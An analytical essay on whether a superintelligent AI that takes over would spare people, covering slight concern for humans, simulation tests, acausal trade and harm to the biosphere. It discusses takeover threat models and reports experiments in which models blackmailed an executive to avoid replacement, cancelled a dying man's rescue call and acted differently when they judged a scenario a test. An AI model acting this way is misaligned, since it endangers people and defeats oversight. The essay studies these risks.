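The argument that an AI would spare people is strongest for an AI that still needs their work, or that would suffer badly in a fight with them. It also holds for an AI whose goals require few resources, or whose industry is in space. It is weak for an AI that can replace people, has nothing to fear from them and wants the land they live on.

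## Whether slight concern for people would save them

An AI that can replace people and has nothing to fear from them might still spare them because it cares about them slightly. A patient AI without rivals would probably lose less than a billionth of its resources by keeping people alive, so it would not have to care much. But its concern would have to include wanting people to stay alive, and it would have to act on that concern.

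### Why an AI might care a little

In his comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year. People would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be just as messy, because the training that forms them is messy. An AI with many minor concerns could easily have one that involves the civilisation that built it.

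Christiano means concern for weak beings that already exist and for what they themselves want. People kill cows for meat, but few would kill a cow for no reason. He thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protect the wishes of weaker creatures. A millionth is about $100 million a year, and people spend far more than that on wildlife conservation alone. If he is right, the only highly intelligent species we know of would give at least a million times the trillionth in dispute, so he finds it strange to be 90% sure that an AI would give less than that trillionth.

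One species is a small sample, and people might be generalising from their own peculiarities. They would probably be wrong, for example, to assume that AIs would love art because people do. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, so people aren't asking about kindness merely because they happen to be kind.

His argument from untidiness can be put in numbers. Suppose an AI has *n* separate preferences, and each has an independent chance *q* of being a slight concern for people. The chance that the AI has at least one such preference is

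1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *q* is one in a thousand, ten preferences give a chance of 1%, a thousand give 63%, and five thousand give more than 99%. But preferences that come from the same training are not independent, and if *q* is practically zero, even a great many won't help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks *q* is practically zero for an AI. He lists about ten accidents that made people kind. For example, their ancestors had to trade favours, could not keep exact track of who was related to whom, and used their own feelings to work out what others felt. An AI has a different history, so he doesn't expect it to become kind. Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion. If ten unrelated accidents can each make a species a little kinder, kindness can't be very hard to produce, and an AI will have accidents of its own. For example, developers train it to imitate people, who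 are often kind, and reward it for treating users well.

Christiano concedes that evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to see when it didn't benefit them, whereas developers go on training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness often lowers the AI's reward during training, the AI will eventually stop being kind. Christiano could accept a probability as low as 50% that an AI would care a little about people, but not 10%.

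### Why an AI might not care at all

Nate Soares writes in his post that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He means concern that lasts after the AI is fully capable and has thought its goals through. Yudkowsky makes the same point in the podcast interview *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*. A computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time still needs all of Windows 11, and he argues that an AI that cares about people a tiny bit likewise needs everything that goes into caring about them fully.

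The comparison to Windows 11 holds for engineers who are trying to build concern for people into an AI. Christiano, however, is talking about concern that nobody aimed for. Nobody gets Windows 11 by accident, but preferences do arise by accident, as kindness did through evolution, and Yudkowsky's own case for misalignment depends on this. The dispute is therefore about how often training would accidentally produce concern for people.

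Yudkowsky and Soares expect such accidents to produce something else. Laura Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, relays a comparison from their book. People evolved to like sweet food because sugar gave them energy, and then they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. An AI that learned to please people might similarly come to want a substitute for pleased people.

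The book's online supplement also warns against assuming that an AI would keep people because they serve its tastes. According to *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI that liked simplifying things would love people because they are so good at it. Elon Musk's company xAI has hoped that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would value people as a source of both. But a superintelligence that wanted simplicity or truth could build something that supplied more of it than people do. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* points out that in chess, a team of a person and an AI beats a person but loses to an AI playing alone.

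This is a good reply to anyone who expects people to be useful to an AI, but an AI that cared about people for their own sake would not look for something more useful to replace them. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument against that kind of concern.

### Replacing people with something better

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI's concern for people to people's concern for nature. Most people would like to preserve nature, but many of them, given the power, would remove the parasites that eat animals alive, because they also dislike suffering. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would have other preferences too, and would probably want to change people to suit them. Soares expects the result to be a facsimile of humanity.

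The supplement also imagines an AI that sincerely wants people to get what they want, and lists ways this could go wrong:

- The AI grants every wish, and somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It keeps people apart so that they can't kill each other, and all but the most cautious ruin their lives with foolish wishes.
- It gives people a small world that satisfies their cruelty as well as their kindness.
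- It holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It lets people change, but steers them towards what it prefers.
- It counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous kind.
- It digitises everyone, and the first uploads to master the simulation become dictators for ever.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these seven scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. The scenarios show that an AI could care about people a little and still give them a terrible future, but they are much weaker evidence for extinction. Living people remain in at least four of them, though in the fifth scenario they may eventually change beyond recognition. Only the first and last clearly end in extinction, the last because uploads don't count as living humans.

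Christiano thinks the argument also misdescribes ordinary kindness. If people tried to help weaker creatures and the creatures hated the proposed help, most people would try something else, without needing a theory of what the creatures would want after ideal reflection. Someone unsure how to help could leave them alone. Soares answers that the harm could come in steps. People might welcome each change an AI offered them and end up as something they would have rejected at the start, much as a teenager with the power to make his opinions permanent might regret using it.

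Soares's answer is convincing about how well people would live under such an AI, but much less convincing about whether they would survive. He partly accepts this, since the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them, although he still thought it more likely to kill them.

### Respect for people who already exist

An AI could spare people without wanting people to exist. Joe Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* describes niceness as giving some weight to what other agents want. On this view, if aliens don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them. An AI with this attitude might never create a human being, and might not mind if people had never existed, but it would hesitate to kill people who already exist.

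An AI that respected existing people would not be satisfied with replacing them with facsimiles, because they would object. The replacement argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that merely likes human-shaped things.

Ryan Greenblatt thinks respect of this kind is fairly natural, though far from guaranteed. He points out that even rather utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But an AI that cared only about how the universe's matter ended up would have no such reluctance, because people just happen to be using some of that matter at the start.

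People's respect for others has limits. If the inhabitants of another planet sincerely wanted to turn themselves and their children into paperclips, many humans would want to save the children by force. An AI could feel the same about a human custom it found appalling. But it could stop the custom without killing anyone, just as the humans would be trying to keep the children alive.

More fundamentally, an AI's respect for existing people might not survive reflection. People once cared about spirits they thought made the crops grow, and stopped caring when they stopped believing in them. A superintelligence might similarly conclude that "what existing people want" was a confused idea. It might also see no reason to favour minds that exist now over better ones it could create. The usual reply is that an AI that cared about people at the start would foresee this and avoid changes to itself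 that it would find horrifying. That seems plausible if the AI can predict where its reflection will lead, but it may not be able to.

Yudkowsky and Soares could also ask why developers who managed to produce this respect wouldn't simply strengthen it until the AI was aligned. But the developers might not know that the respect was there, or how to strengthen it. They could end up with an AI that gave respect for people a billionth of the weight in its values and used nearly all its resources for other goals.

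### One choice or thousands

An AI that cares slightly about people won't necessarily spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who loves peaches and mildly likes apples buys peaches every time, and an AI that mildly liked people might likewise find a better use for every star. Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means that the AI would actually give up a billionth of its resources for people, whatever else it could do with them, so he wouldn't count an AI that gave them nothing.

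Concern could also be an unreliable habit instead of a settled policy. An AI might choose to spare people when someone asks it once, but it has to go on sparing them through every stage of its expansion, and it only has to kill them once. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions that could kill everyone, and each time has an independent 99% chance of choosing to spare them. People survive all of them with a probability of

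0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000.

Real decisions would not be independent, because an AI that weighs the same loss against the same concern for people should reach the same answer every time. If it knew that its concern wavered, it could also commit early to protecting people, for instance by building them a shelter with its own power supply and putting a separate system in charge of it. So the calculation mostly applies to an AI that is careless about its own preferences, and a superintelligence has good reasons to be careful about them.

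AIs' slight concern for people might instead disappear as they design their successors. Natural selection would remove it very slowly if it barely reduced their growth. A line of AIs that gave up a billionth of its growth each generation would be only about a millionth smaller than its rivals after 1,000 generations. Selection would work much faster during a race between equally matched AIs. Designers in a hurry might also drop anything that didn't help them win, without checking whether it slowed them down.

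### Concern too small to act on

People often fail to act on small concerns. The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny Australian bat, had been declining steeply for years before the government approved an attempt to breed it in captivity in 2009. The last detection of the bat came about two months later. Nobody in the government wanted it to die out, and saving it would have cost a trivial part of the national budget.

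Greenblatt thinks a similar failure by an AI is plausible but unlikely, because an AI has to deal with people to take power from them and so will already have considered what to do with them.

An AI that set aside even a trillionth of the Sun's output for people could do a great deal of thinking about them. This weakens the argument, made by some people, that an AI would not find it worthwhile even to consider sparing people because including them in its plans would complicate every calculation. The argument is stronger early on, when the AI has only Earth's power stations and is in a hurry.

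John Clark Levin, in a 2026 criticism of Greenblatt's notes, doubts that slight concern for people would often save them. He argues that billions would die and the rest survive only if the AI had a "Goldilocks-level" preference, caring enough to take power without killing everyone but too little to prevent billions of deaths as a side effect. He also expects people to fight back once they saw the oceans heating up, which would give the AI a reason to kill them all. He compares the outcomes to those of fatal airliner crashes. About half of these crashes kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the people on board.

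The range of preferences is wider than the word "Goldilocks" suggests. A patient AI without rivals would need to value people's survival at one part in 60 billion of its resources to accept a month's delay. To give up one percentage point of its chance of winning, it would need to value the people it would otherwise kill at about one part in a hundred of its resources. Those levels differ by a factor of 600 million, and an AI anywhere between them could kill billions to win and then spare the survivors. Nobody knows how likely an AI's concern for people is to fall in that range.

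Levin's point about resistance is better. It applies to an AI that still has something to fear when the warming begins, and such an AI might kill the survivors. But if the takeover is already complete by then, people can't do much to the AI, and guarding them takes few of its resources.

### Slight hostility

An AI's slight preference about people could also be hostile. Christiano mentions that AIs "may just not like humans very much". Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, suggests that because people appear all through an AI's training, its goals could come to involve them in harmful ways as well as kind ones. He guesses that a direct motive to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, adds about an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

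Greenblatt's estimates are low partly because he expects an AI, on reflection, to drop a goal as specific as changing the state of the particular people now alive. But wanting those same people to live is just as specific, so reflection might remove that too. His best defence is that concern for people can follow from a general respect for existing agents. Training on human approval seems less likely to produce a general wish to harm such agents.

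People's treatment of animals is a less comforting precedent than Christiano suggests. Humanity spends more than a millionth of its resources on protecting animals, but it spends far more on raising and killing them. An AI with both friendly and unfriendly preferences would act on the balance of the two. Farming is a poor model of extinction, though, because farmers have a use for living animals and breed more of them. Even an AI that hated people might want to keep them alive to hurt them, which could be worse than extinction.

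An AI could also have a friendly-sounding purpose that didn't include people, such as making Earth beautiful or filling it with intelligent life. Greenblatt answers that it could keep people alive somewhere else using few resources. It would do so only if it also cared about the people.

Levin thinks the discussion assumes that AIs would be too coolly calculating. When current AIs defy people, he writes, they are usually lapsing into a hallucinating, psychotic or openly malicious persona. He imagines a superintelligence whose physics experiment upsets its understanding of the world so badly that it sets out to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit his description, because they were methodical. Still, even if only some misaligned AIs were malicious or unstable, the fact that sparing people would take few resources would not restrain those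 AIs.

### Experiments on current models

Researchers have begun to measure how language models value human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a scale of value to the choices. Larger models chose more consistently. Some outcomes involved different numbers of people in different countries, so the team could estimate how many lives in one country a model valued as much as one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

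The method partly created these results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated comparisons of this kind but let the model say it had no preference, and GPT-4o then usually declined to rank people by country. Someone who has to choose between two lives he values equally may decide by a trivial detail, and if the same detail decides every time, his choices will look like a preference.

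The scale is also a poor guide to extinction. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value *U* of saving *N* lives rises with the logarithm of *N*:

*U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the model's answers. On such a curve, going from one life saved to a thousand adds as much value as going from a million to a billion. This may describe how a model answers questions about modest numbers, but nobody should use it to work out what an AI would give up to save eight billion people.

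In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was about to die in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models were willing to cancel it. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the action was wrong, then took it because it served their goal. This is closer to cold calculation than to the psychotic personas that Levin describes.

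The researchers admitted that the lethal scenario was highly contrived. It left models few alternatives, and some may have treated it as fiction. In one version of the blackmail test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was a test.

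Even taken at face value, the lethal result doesn't show whether those models have slight concern for people. The model stood to lose its position and its goal, nearly everything it had in the scenario. An AI might kill someone to avoid losing everything and still refuse to kill him for a billionth of its resources. So the experiment is better evidence about killing during a takeover than about what an AI would do with the survivors.

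Current models also lack the settled preferences of a superintelligence. They answer within minutes, and their answers can change with the wording of a question. None has redesigned itself or reflected for long on its preferences. And developers will train later systems differently, partly in response to tests like these.

A direct way to test whether a model cares even slightly about people would be to offer it something almost worthless in exchange for a human life. Most current models would presumably refuse. But training rewards refusal, so a model that didn't care about people and had only learned what developers want to hear would refuse too.

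## Sparing people because of other powerful beings

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if someone else gave it an incentive to. People couldn't provide that incentive after a takeover. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people would have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. But an AI that had beaten humanity might expect to deal with beings as powerful as itself.

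Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care about things like human survival. Even if nearly all of them had better uses for their resources, a tiny fraction could offer enough to compensate the AI for sparing people. He adds that it isn't obvious that a misaligned AI would care about their offers.

### Selling people to aliens

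The simplest version is ordinary trade. An AI expanding through space might meet aliens, or AIs that aliens had built, who would give it resources in exchange for living people or records of their minds. If the AI thought such a buyer likely enough, it would have reason to keep the people or records even without a prior offer. It would then hand them over because the buyer could withhold the resources until it did.

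Nate Soares expects an indifferent AI to kill everyone, but in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?* he wrote that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. Another commenter asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want people in a zoo. The commenter then suggested that there may be many kinds of alien, so some could want people even if the average alien didn't.

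The AI would probably have to wait a long time for a buyer. Matolcsi estimates in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common they would already have conquered Earth. Even if both sides expanded at almost the speed of light, they would take about 50 million years to meet. An AI could store brain scans for that long much more easily than it could look after a living population, and it could grow new bodies later if a buyer wanted them. So the prospect of trade gives an AI a fairly good reason to record people before killing them but a weaker reason to keep anyone alive, and humanity would be extinct if only the recordings remained.

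An AI would have more reason to keep people alive if it expected buyers to offer much more for living people, or to shun an AI that had killed its makers. One reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research put the chance that an AI would spare people for the sake of any kind of trade with aliens at only 5–10%. The reader thought the aliens would have to be not just kind but sad about the loss of humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for.

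### Being tested in a simulation

An AI might also spare people because it suspects that its world is a simulation, run by someone who wants to see how it treats the weak. Matolcsi traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and says that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mentions it briefly as "anthropic capture". proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity From a Malicious AI* (2021) describes a letter to the AI in which Alexey Turchin gives it practical reasons not to exterminate humanity, including that people may be monitoring its benevolence from outside a simulation.

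Matolcsi's proposal is more detailed. Suppose humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. Humanity then simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI, realistically enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To pass the test, it has to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It also has to rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.

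If the AI passes, the examiners reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or first investigates whether it is in a simulation, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

An AI in the real world can learn of this offer from its training data or work it out for itself. Matolcsi says he published the post mainly to give such an AI evidence that some people would honour the offer. If successful civilisations run enough tests, most AIs that seem to have taken over an Earth will be in a test. An AI that really has taken over can't tell that it isn't being tested, so it behaves as though it were.

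The argument depends on the AI binding itself not to harm people before it spreads across the galaxy. As it spreads, it will find it harder and harder to believe that anyone would simulate so much space, but it keeps to its commitment even after it becomes sure that nobody is watching.

The AI might detect a simulation sooner. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, so an AI could try a problem too large for the examiners' computers and check whether it got the right answer. Matolcsi replies that the AI doesn't know how much computing power exists outside, or even whether the same physics applies there. Examiners could also tamper with its senses or its reasoning. As a last resort, they could run the test on a real planet with fake stars in the sky.

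### How small the chance of a test can be

Suppose an AI gives probability *p* to being in a test, and would gain a share *g* of the resources it hopes for if it passed. Sparing people would lose it a share *c*. It should spare them if

*pg* > *c*.

This rule is slightly too demanding, because an AI inside a simulation isn't giving up any real galaxies. Let *c* be one billionth, which is probably more than a patient AI without rivals would lose by keeping people alive.

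| Reward for passing (*g*) | Chance of a test (*p*) must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | Certainty, so the AI never spares people |

With a reward of 1%, the AI could be 99.9999% sure that its world was real and still have reason to spare people. But Matolcsi's opening offer of ten planets is far too small for an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible, which loses thousands of stars with every second of delay. Matolcsi accepts that delay may be the AI's main loss, and proposes that the examiners find out how much each AI expects to lose and give it considerably more. He thinks enough people would contribute to raise one part in ten million of humanity's future resources. With *g* at that level, the AI would spare people if it put the chance of a test above 1%.

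An AI with a modest goal would need much less persuading to spare people. Matolcsi suggests that an AI that only wants to go on existing would, if it is being tested, have a 50% chance of survival by sparing people and at most 25% otherwise. Even if the AI thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is being tested, sparing people raises its overall chance of survival by at least a quarter of a percentage point. It gives up almost nothing by doing so, because it has little use for distant galaxies.

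### Tests that reward something else

The calculation changes if other examiners might want the opposite. Suppose the AI also gives probability *q* to a test that rewards it for using up the Earth immediately, and that the prize for passing is a share *h*. It should now spare people only if

*pg* − *qh* > *c*.

Suppose *p* is one in ten thousand and both prizes are 1%. Without the rival test, the AI's expected gain from sparing people is *pg*, or one in a million, which is a thousand times what it gives up by sparing them. If *q* equals *p*, the two tests cancel out and the AI kills people to keep a billionth of its resources. If *q* is 1% lower than *p*, the AI expects to gain ten times as much from sparing people as it loses. If *q* is 1% higher, it should kill them even if it has no use for the Earth.

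Whether people lived would therefore depend on small differences between two guesses about unknown beings. Matolcsi doesn't think the guesses would be so close. A simulation of Earth just before a takeover would mostly interest Earth's successors, and he expects successors who share human values to have at least as much reason to run one as misaligned AIs do. Many other possible tests wouldn't involve people. An AI that suspected its examiner wanted gold obelisks could build a few and leave humanity alone. But Matolcsi admits that the AI might think of so many possible examiners that it ignored all of them.

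The AI could also run tests of its own. A comment under Matolcsi's post imagines an AI that wins, kills everyone and then simulates its own past many times, so that its younger self won't believe that humans are running the simulation. Suppose humanity keeps control in 1% of possible worlds and runs a million simulations in each. If the AIs that won the other worlds each ran about ten million, a young AI in a simulation would have only about one chance in a thousand that humans were running it.

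Matolcsi replies that running the simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the AIs that pass. An AI that wants every planet for itself wouldn't offer much, so it would struggle to offer more than people who want to save lives. He also concedes that a perfectly rational AI should consider the total reward rather than the number of simulations. A million tests with a prize of ten planets each are worth the same to it as one test with a prize of ten million. He proposes many tests in case the AI is less rational.

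Some AIs wouldn't respond to the prospect of a reward. Matolcsi mentions one that refuses to give up a planet it can see for a reward from beings it can't. An AI might also want a reward that no decent examiner would give, such as the chance to torture someone. Neither a reward for sparing people nor slight concern for them would do much to prevent mass killing during the takeover itself.

### Payment from worlds where people kept control

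In acausal trade, neither side has to fool the other. Some physicists think that whenever a quantum event could turn out in several ways, all of them happen, in separate branches of reality. If so, there may be branches in which people solved the alignment problem. People there can't send anything to a branch that an AI has taken over, but they can work out what that AI wants. They could then build some of it in their own branch if they predict that the AI spares people in its branch. An AI that cares about paperclips in every branch would get more of them by letting people live. It would keep the deal because people who predicted that it would cheat wouldn't make any paperclips for it.

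The rule is the same as for the tests. If people kept control in 1% of branches and spent a millionth of their resources on such payments, the AI could expect to gain one part in a hundred million, ten times the billionth it would lose by sparing people.

Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks such arguments are quite strong when the share of resources is so small. People would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. He also mentions evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which starts from the idea that a large enough universe contains many agents that reason alike. If an AI does a small favour for someone else's goals, this is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, and some of them will be favouring the AI's goals. Christiano thinks this could make an AI care "a tiny, tiny bit" about anything that matters a lot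 to any evolved civilisation.

Soares replied that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely, though he hadn't yet written up his reasons. One difficulty is that the argument works only for an AI that treats its own choice as evidence about what others do. Two copies of the same program have reason to cooperate because each knows the other will make the same choice. An AI has no such reason to cooperate with people, who built it without being able to predict how it would treat them. It would have to expect any benefit from sparing them to come from other agents that reason as it does and care about people.

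### Whether anyone could afford to pay

Matolcsi wrote his post in reply to Soares, who argued in 2022 that decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, wouldn't save people from a misaligned AI. Soares doubts that anyone will be able and willing to make an AI a good enough offer, though he doesn't dispute that it would accept one.

Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of solving alignment may still be wrong to expect success in half of all branches. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. You would give the first toss a 50% chance of heads, but a hundred tosses would come up all heads or all tails. Likewise, alignment may be easy enough for nearly every branch to succeed or hard enough for nearly every branch to fail. An AI that has taken over has evidence that alignment was hard.

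Soares imagines that success would have required 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, so only one branch in 2<sup>75</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, would have survivors. By Ord's lower estimate, the survivors in each such branch could reach 10<sup>21</sup> stars. Even if they gave away all of them, they could offer each lost branch only about a fortieth of a star.

Matolcsi answers that the survivors could come from branches of our history that diverged decades or centuries ago, where different people were born and handled AI better. In the comments under his post, Soares agreed that 75 such events would very likely be enough if they began fifty years ago, but guessed that it would take more starting from today. He added that more distant survivors would have many more lost civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

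Matolcsi and another commenter also thought that Soares's estimate didn't fit with his decision to work on AI safety. If one researcher's career reduces the risk of a takeover by one in ten billion, humanity should survive in at least about one branch in ten billion, because quantum chance decades ago could have decided whether somebody that useful was born. That is vastly more than one in 2<sup>75</sup>. This seems right, but survivors in one branch in ten billion would still have to give up a sixth of everything they owned to compensate AIs for a month's delay. The trade looks feasible only if people keep control in a much larger share of branches.

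Soares also objected that AIs will have many different goals, so survivors can't easily tell whether the AI in a given branch would have spared people in exchange for paperclips or gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks survivors could simulate how such AIs arise, estimate how common each goal is, and divide the resources they offer in proportion. If obelisk-builders are one in a hundred of the AIs that win, they receive a hundredth of the resources and bear a hundredth of the losses, so the number of different goals makes no difference.

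Soares raised a related objection, that rescuers might be unable to tell lost civilisations that really existed from ones that merely could have existed. He withdrew it after Matolcsi persuaded him it was wrong.

### Whether anyone would want to

Survivors with enough resources to make the trade might prefer to use them in their own world. Soares guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, since people in the same place can enjoy each other's company. Matolcsi agrees that the trade is bad for anyone who only wants as much happiness as possible, because it gives up several planets in one world to save one in another. He still wants to make the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he expects at least some people in a free future to feel the same.

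Matolcsi wanted to commit himself now, for fear that he would lose interest once he was safe. Wei Dai, a commenter, replied that nobody can bind his future self in this way. A child might vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up, but the adult will ignore the vow. Matolcsi thought the adult would keep it if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai wasn't convinced, because an extra dollar matters little to a rich person today, but someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives can always use another planet. Another commenter pointed out that the AI wouldn't know whether the promise would be kept either, so it might put the chance at a half, which would only double the reward it needed.

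The payers might also help people without keeping anyone on Earth alive. In the same discussion, Soares suggests that distant rescuers could avoid having to trade with an AI by running simulations of the people who died, instead of paying it to spare them. Nearby aliens could buy stored minds. He thinks such a sale is more likely than a rescue by humanity's surviving branches, though he warns that the buyers might alter people to suit their tastes.

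For these reasons, Soares still thinks it fair to say that AI will kill everyone, with a caveat about exotic cases in which aliens pay for people's brain-states. Matolcsi thinks his own argument is a strong case against putting the chance of that outcome above 80%. They disagree partly about what payers would ask for. Matolcsi would pay ten planets if the AI left people alone, but only two if it killed their bodies and ran them as uploads. An AI would have a reason to keep people alive if it expected offers like his, but not if it expected buyers to accept recordings.

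Greenblatt mentions in his notes for Redwood Research that an outside party might also offer an AI something to harm people, as a threat against others who care about them, which could be worse for the victims than death. He considers this unlikely, since it is unclear why anybody would bother with such a powerless group.

### Letters to a future superintelligence

Some people have written up these arguments in the hope that a future AI will read them. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) is an open letter to the AI that gives a long list of reasons to preserve humanity. For example, the AI might discover a use for people later, and recreating them could take more resources than keeping them. It might be in a simulation or a trap, or it might meet aliens or other AIs that disapprove of extermination. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti,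 2025) updates the letter and tries to make its arguments less centred on humans.

James Miller, an economist who co-wrote the appeal, argues in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* that humanity's best chance is for even an unaligned AI to see a practical benefit in preserving people. He cautiously puts the probability of survival at 10% to 40%.

A published rebuttal, written partly for the AI to read, answers the appeal reason by reason. Its best point is that an AI could get nearly every benefit on the list from a few thousand people, just as people can conserve three-toed sloths without keeping a billion of them. The AI could keep those people in a space habitat and cut off their air if they rebelled. The rebuttal also suggests ruining Earth's biosphere so that no one could use the planet as a base for building rival AIs. Most of the appeal's reasons are indeed reasons to keep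 a sample of humanity, so they might prevent extinction and still leave more than 99.9% of people dead.

The rebuttal is weaker on simulations. It treats the idea as a kind of religion aimed at machines, and argues that an AI that took it seriously would remain a prisoner, so it should risk being wrong to gain its freedom. But Matolcsi's proposal would restrict an AI much less than that, since it could conquer the rest of the universe as long as it left people on Earth alone.

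An AI would also have reason to distrust the letters. A commenter on Turchin's earlier letter, *Message to Any Future AI*, said it shows that its author would argue against extermination whether or not the argument was true. Turchin replied that the AI could reach the same conclusions by itself. He addressed the letter to a young AI, smarter than people but not yet all-powerful. Such an AI has more reason than an all-powerful one to worry about who might be watching it, but it may still need to kill people to win.

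One commenter under the 2023 appeal worried that it might reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of suffering, because an AI that kept people only as insurance would have no reason of its own to give them lives worth living. The commenter wasn't sure that the appeal would have either effect.

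## The rest of life on Earth

Some warnings about AI predict the death of all life on Earth. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he would expect "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth" to die soon afterwards. *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* (Torres 2022) argues that the case for human extinction is equally a case for the loss of the whole biosphere. Torres therefore called superintelligence an environmental risk and wanted a protest movement against it, modelled on the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the narrower claim that an indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. Sentient life means beings that can feel, which presumably leaves out plants and bacteria.

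The end of all life would include human extinction, but people could die out and leave nearly everything else alive, as in Čapek's play, where dogs outlive them. Losing nature in the everyday sense of forests, reefs and wild animals would also fall far short of sterilising the planet, which means killing every microbe.

### Motives that stop at people

An AI might kill people to win power or to stop them from building a rival. Neither motive gives it much reason to kill anything else, because other species don't build AIs. If the AI killed people with a disease that infects only humans, most wild species would probably benefit from the end of farming, fishing and logging.

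An AI seeking security could still harm nature indirectly. It might burn forests where survivors were hiding, or ruin the biosphere so that nobody could use the planet as a base against it, as proposed in the published rebuttal to the 2023 open letter. But it would need to destroy only what its enemies could use, for example to build a datacentre, and that would not include bacteria on the sea floor.

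Industrial expansion threatens nature more than it threatens people. A person can move into a cooled building and eat food grown under lamps, but a rainforest needs its own land, rain and sunlight. In *AI 2027*, the prairies and icecaps disappear before the people do. Waste heat would also kill coral reefs long before it endangered people in the coldest regions.

Torres's argument therefore holds for only one of the two motives. In most of Torres's examples, the AI wants resources. An AI told to cure cancer turns the planet into laboratories, and one told to prove a mathematical conjecture turns it into a computer. Those uses would destroy forests as well as cities. An AI that killed people because it feared them would endanger humanity but pose little risk to the environment.

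### The price of an intact Earth

An AI with slight concern for life would have to give up more to keep some things than others. In the notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt ranks three options by how much the AI would have to give up.

| What the AI keeps | Share of its resources | Living people | Wild ecosystems |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as uploads | About a trillionth, perhaps less | No | No |
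| People in shelters | More than for uploads, but well under a billionth | Yes | No |
| An intact Earth | More than for shelters, but probably still under a billionth | Yes | Yes |

Comparing how much sunlight each requires gives a rough check on the order of the last two rows. Leaving the whole planet its sunlight takes more than 200 times as much of the Sun's output as growing food for eight billion people. In both cases, though, the delay to the AI's expansion probably matters more than the sunlight.

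An AI could therefore care enough to keep people alive without preserving the rest of nature. Greenblatt describes one that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere while people live in a shelter. Some other life would survive with them, since people need crops and carry trillions of bacteria. If the AI kept people only as uploads, they wouldn't need the crops or bacteria either.

The opposite outcome, in which people die and ecosystems survive, is harder to explain by the resources the AI would save. An AI that had already agreed to leave Earth its sunlight and keep it cool would give up very little more by leaving people there as well. It would need another reason to kill them, such as fear of a revolt or dislike of what people do to other species. Or it might have killed them during the takeover, before it was in a position to be generous.

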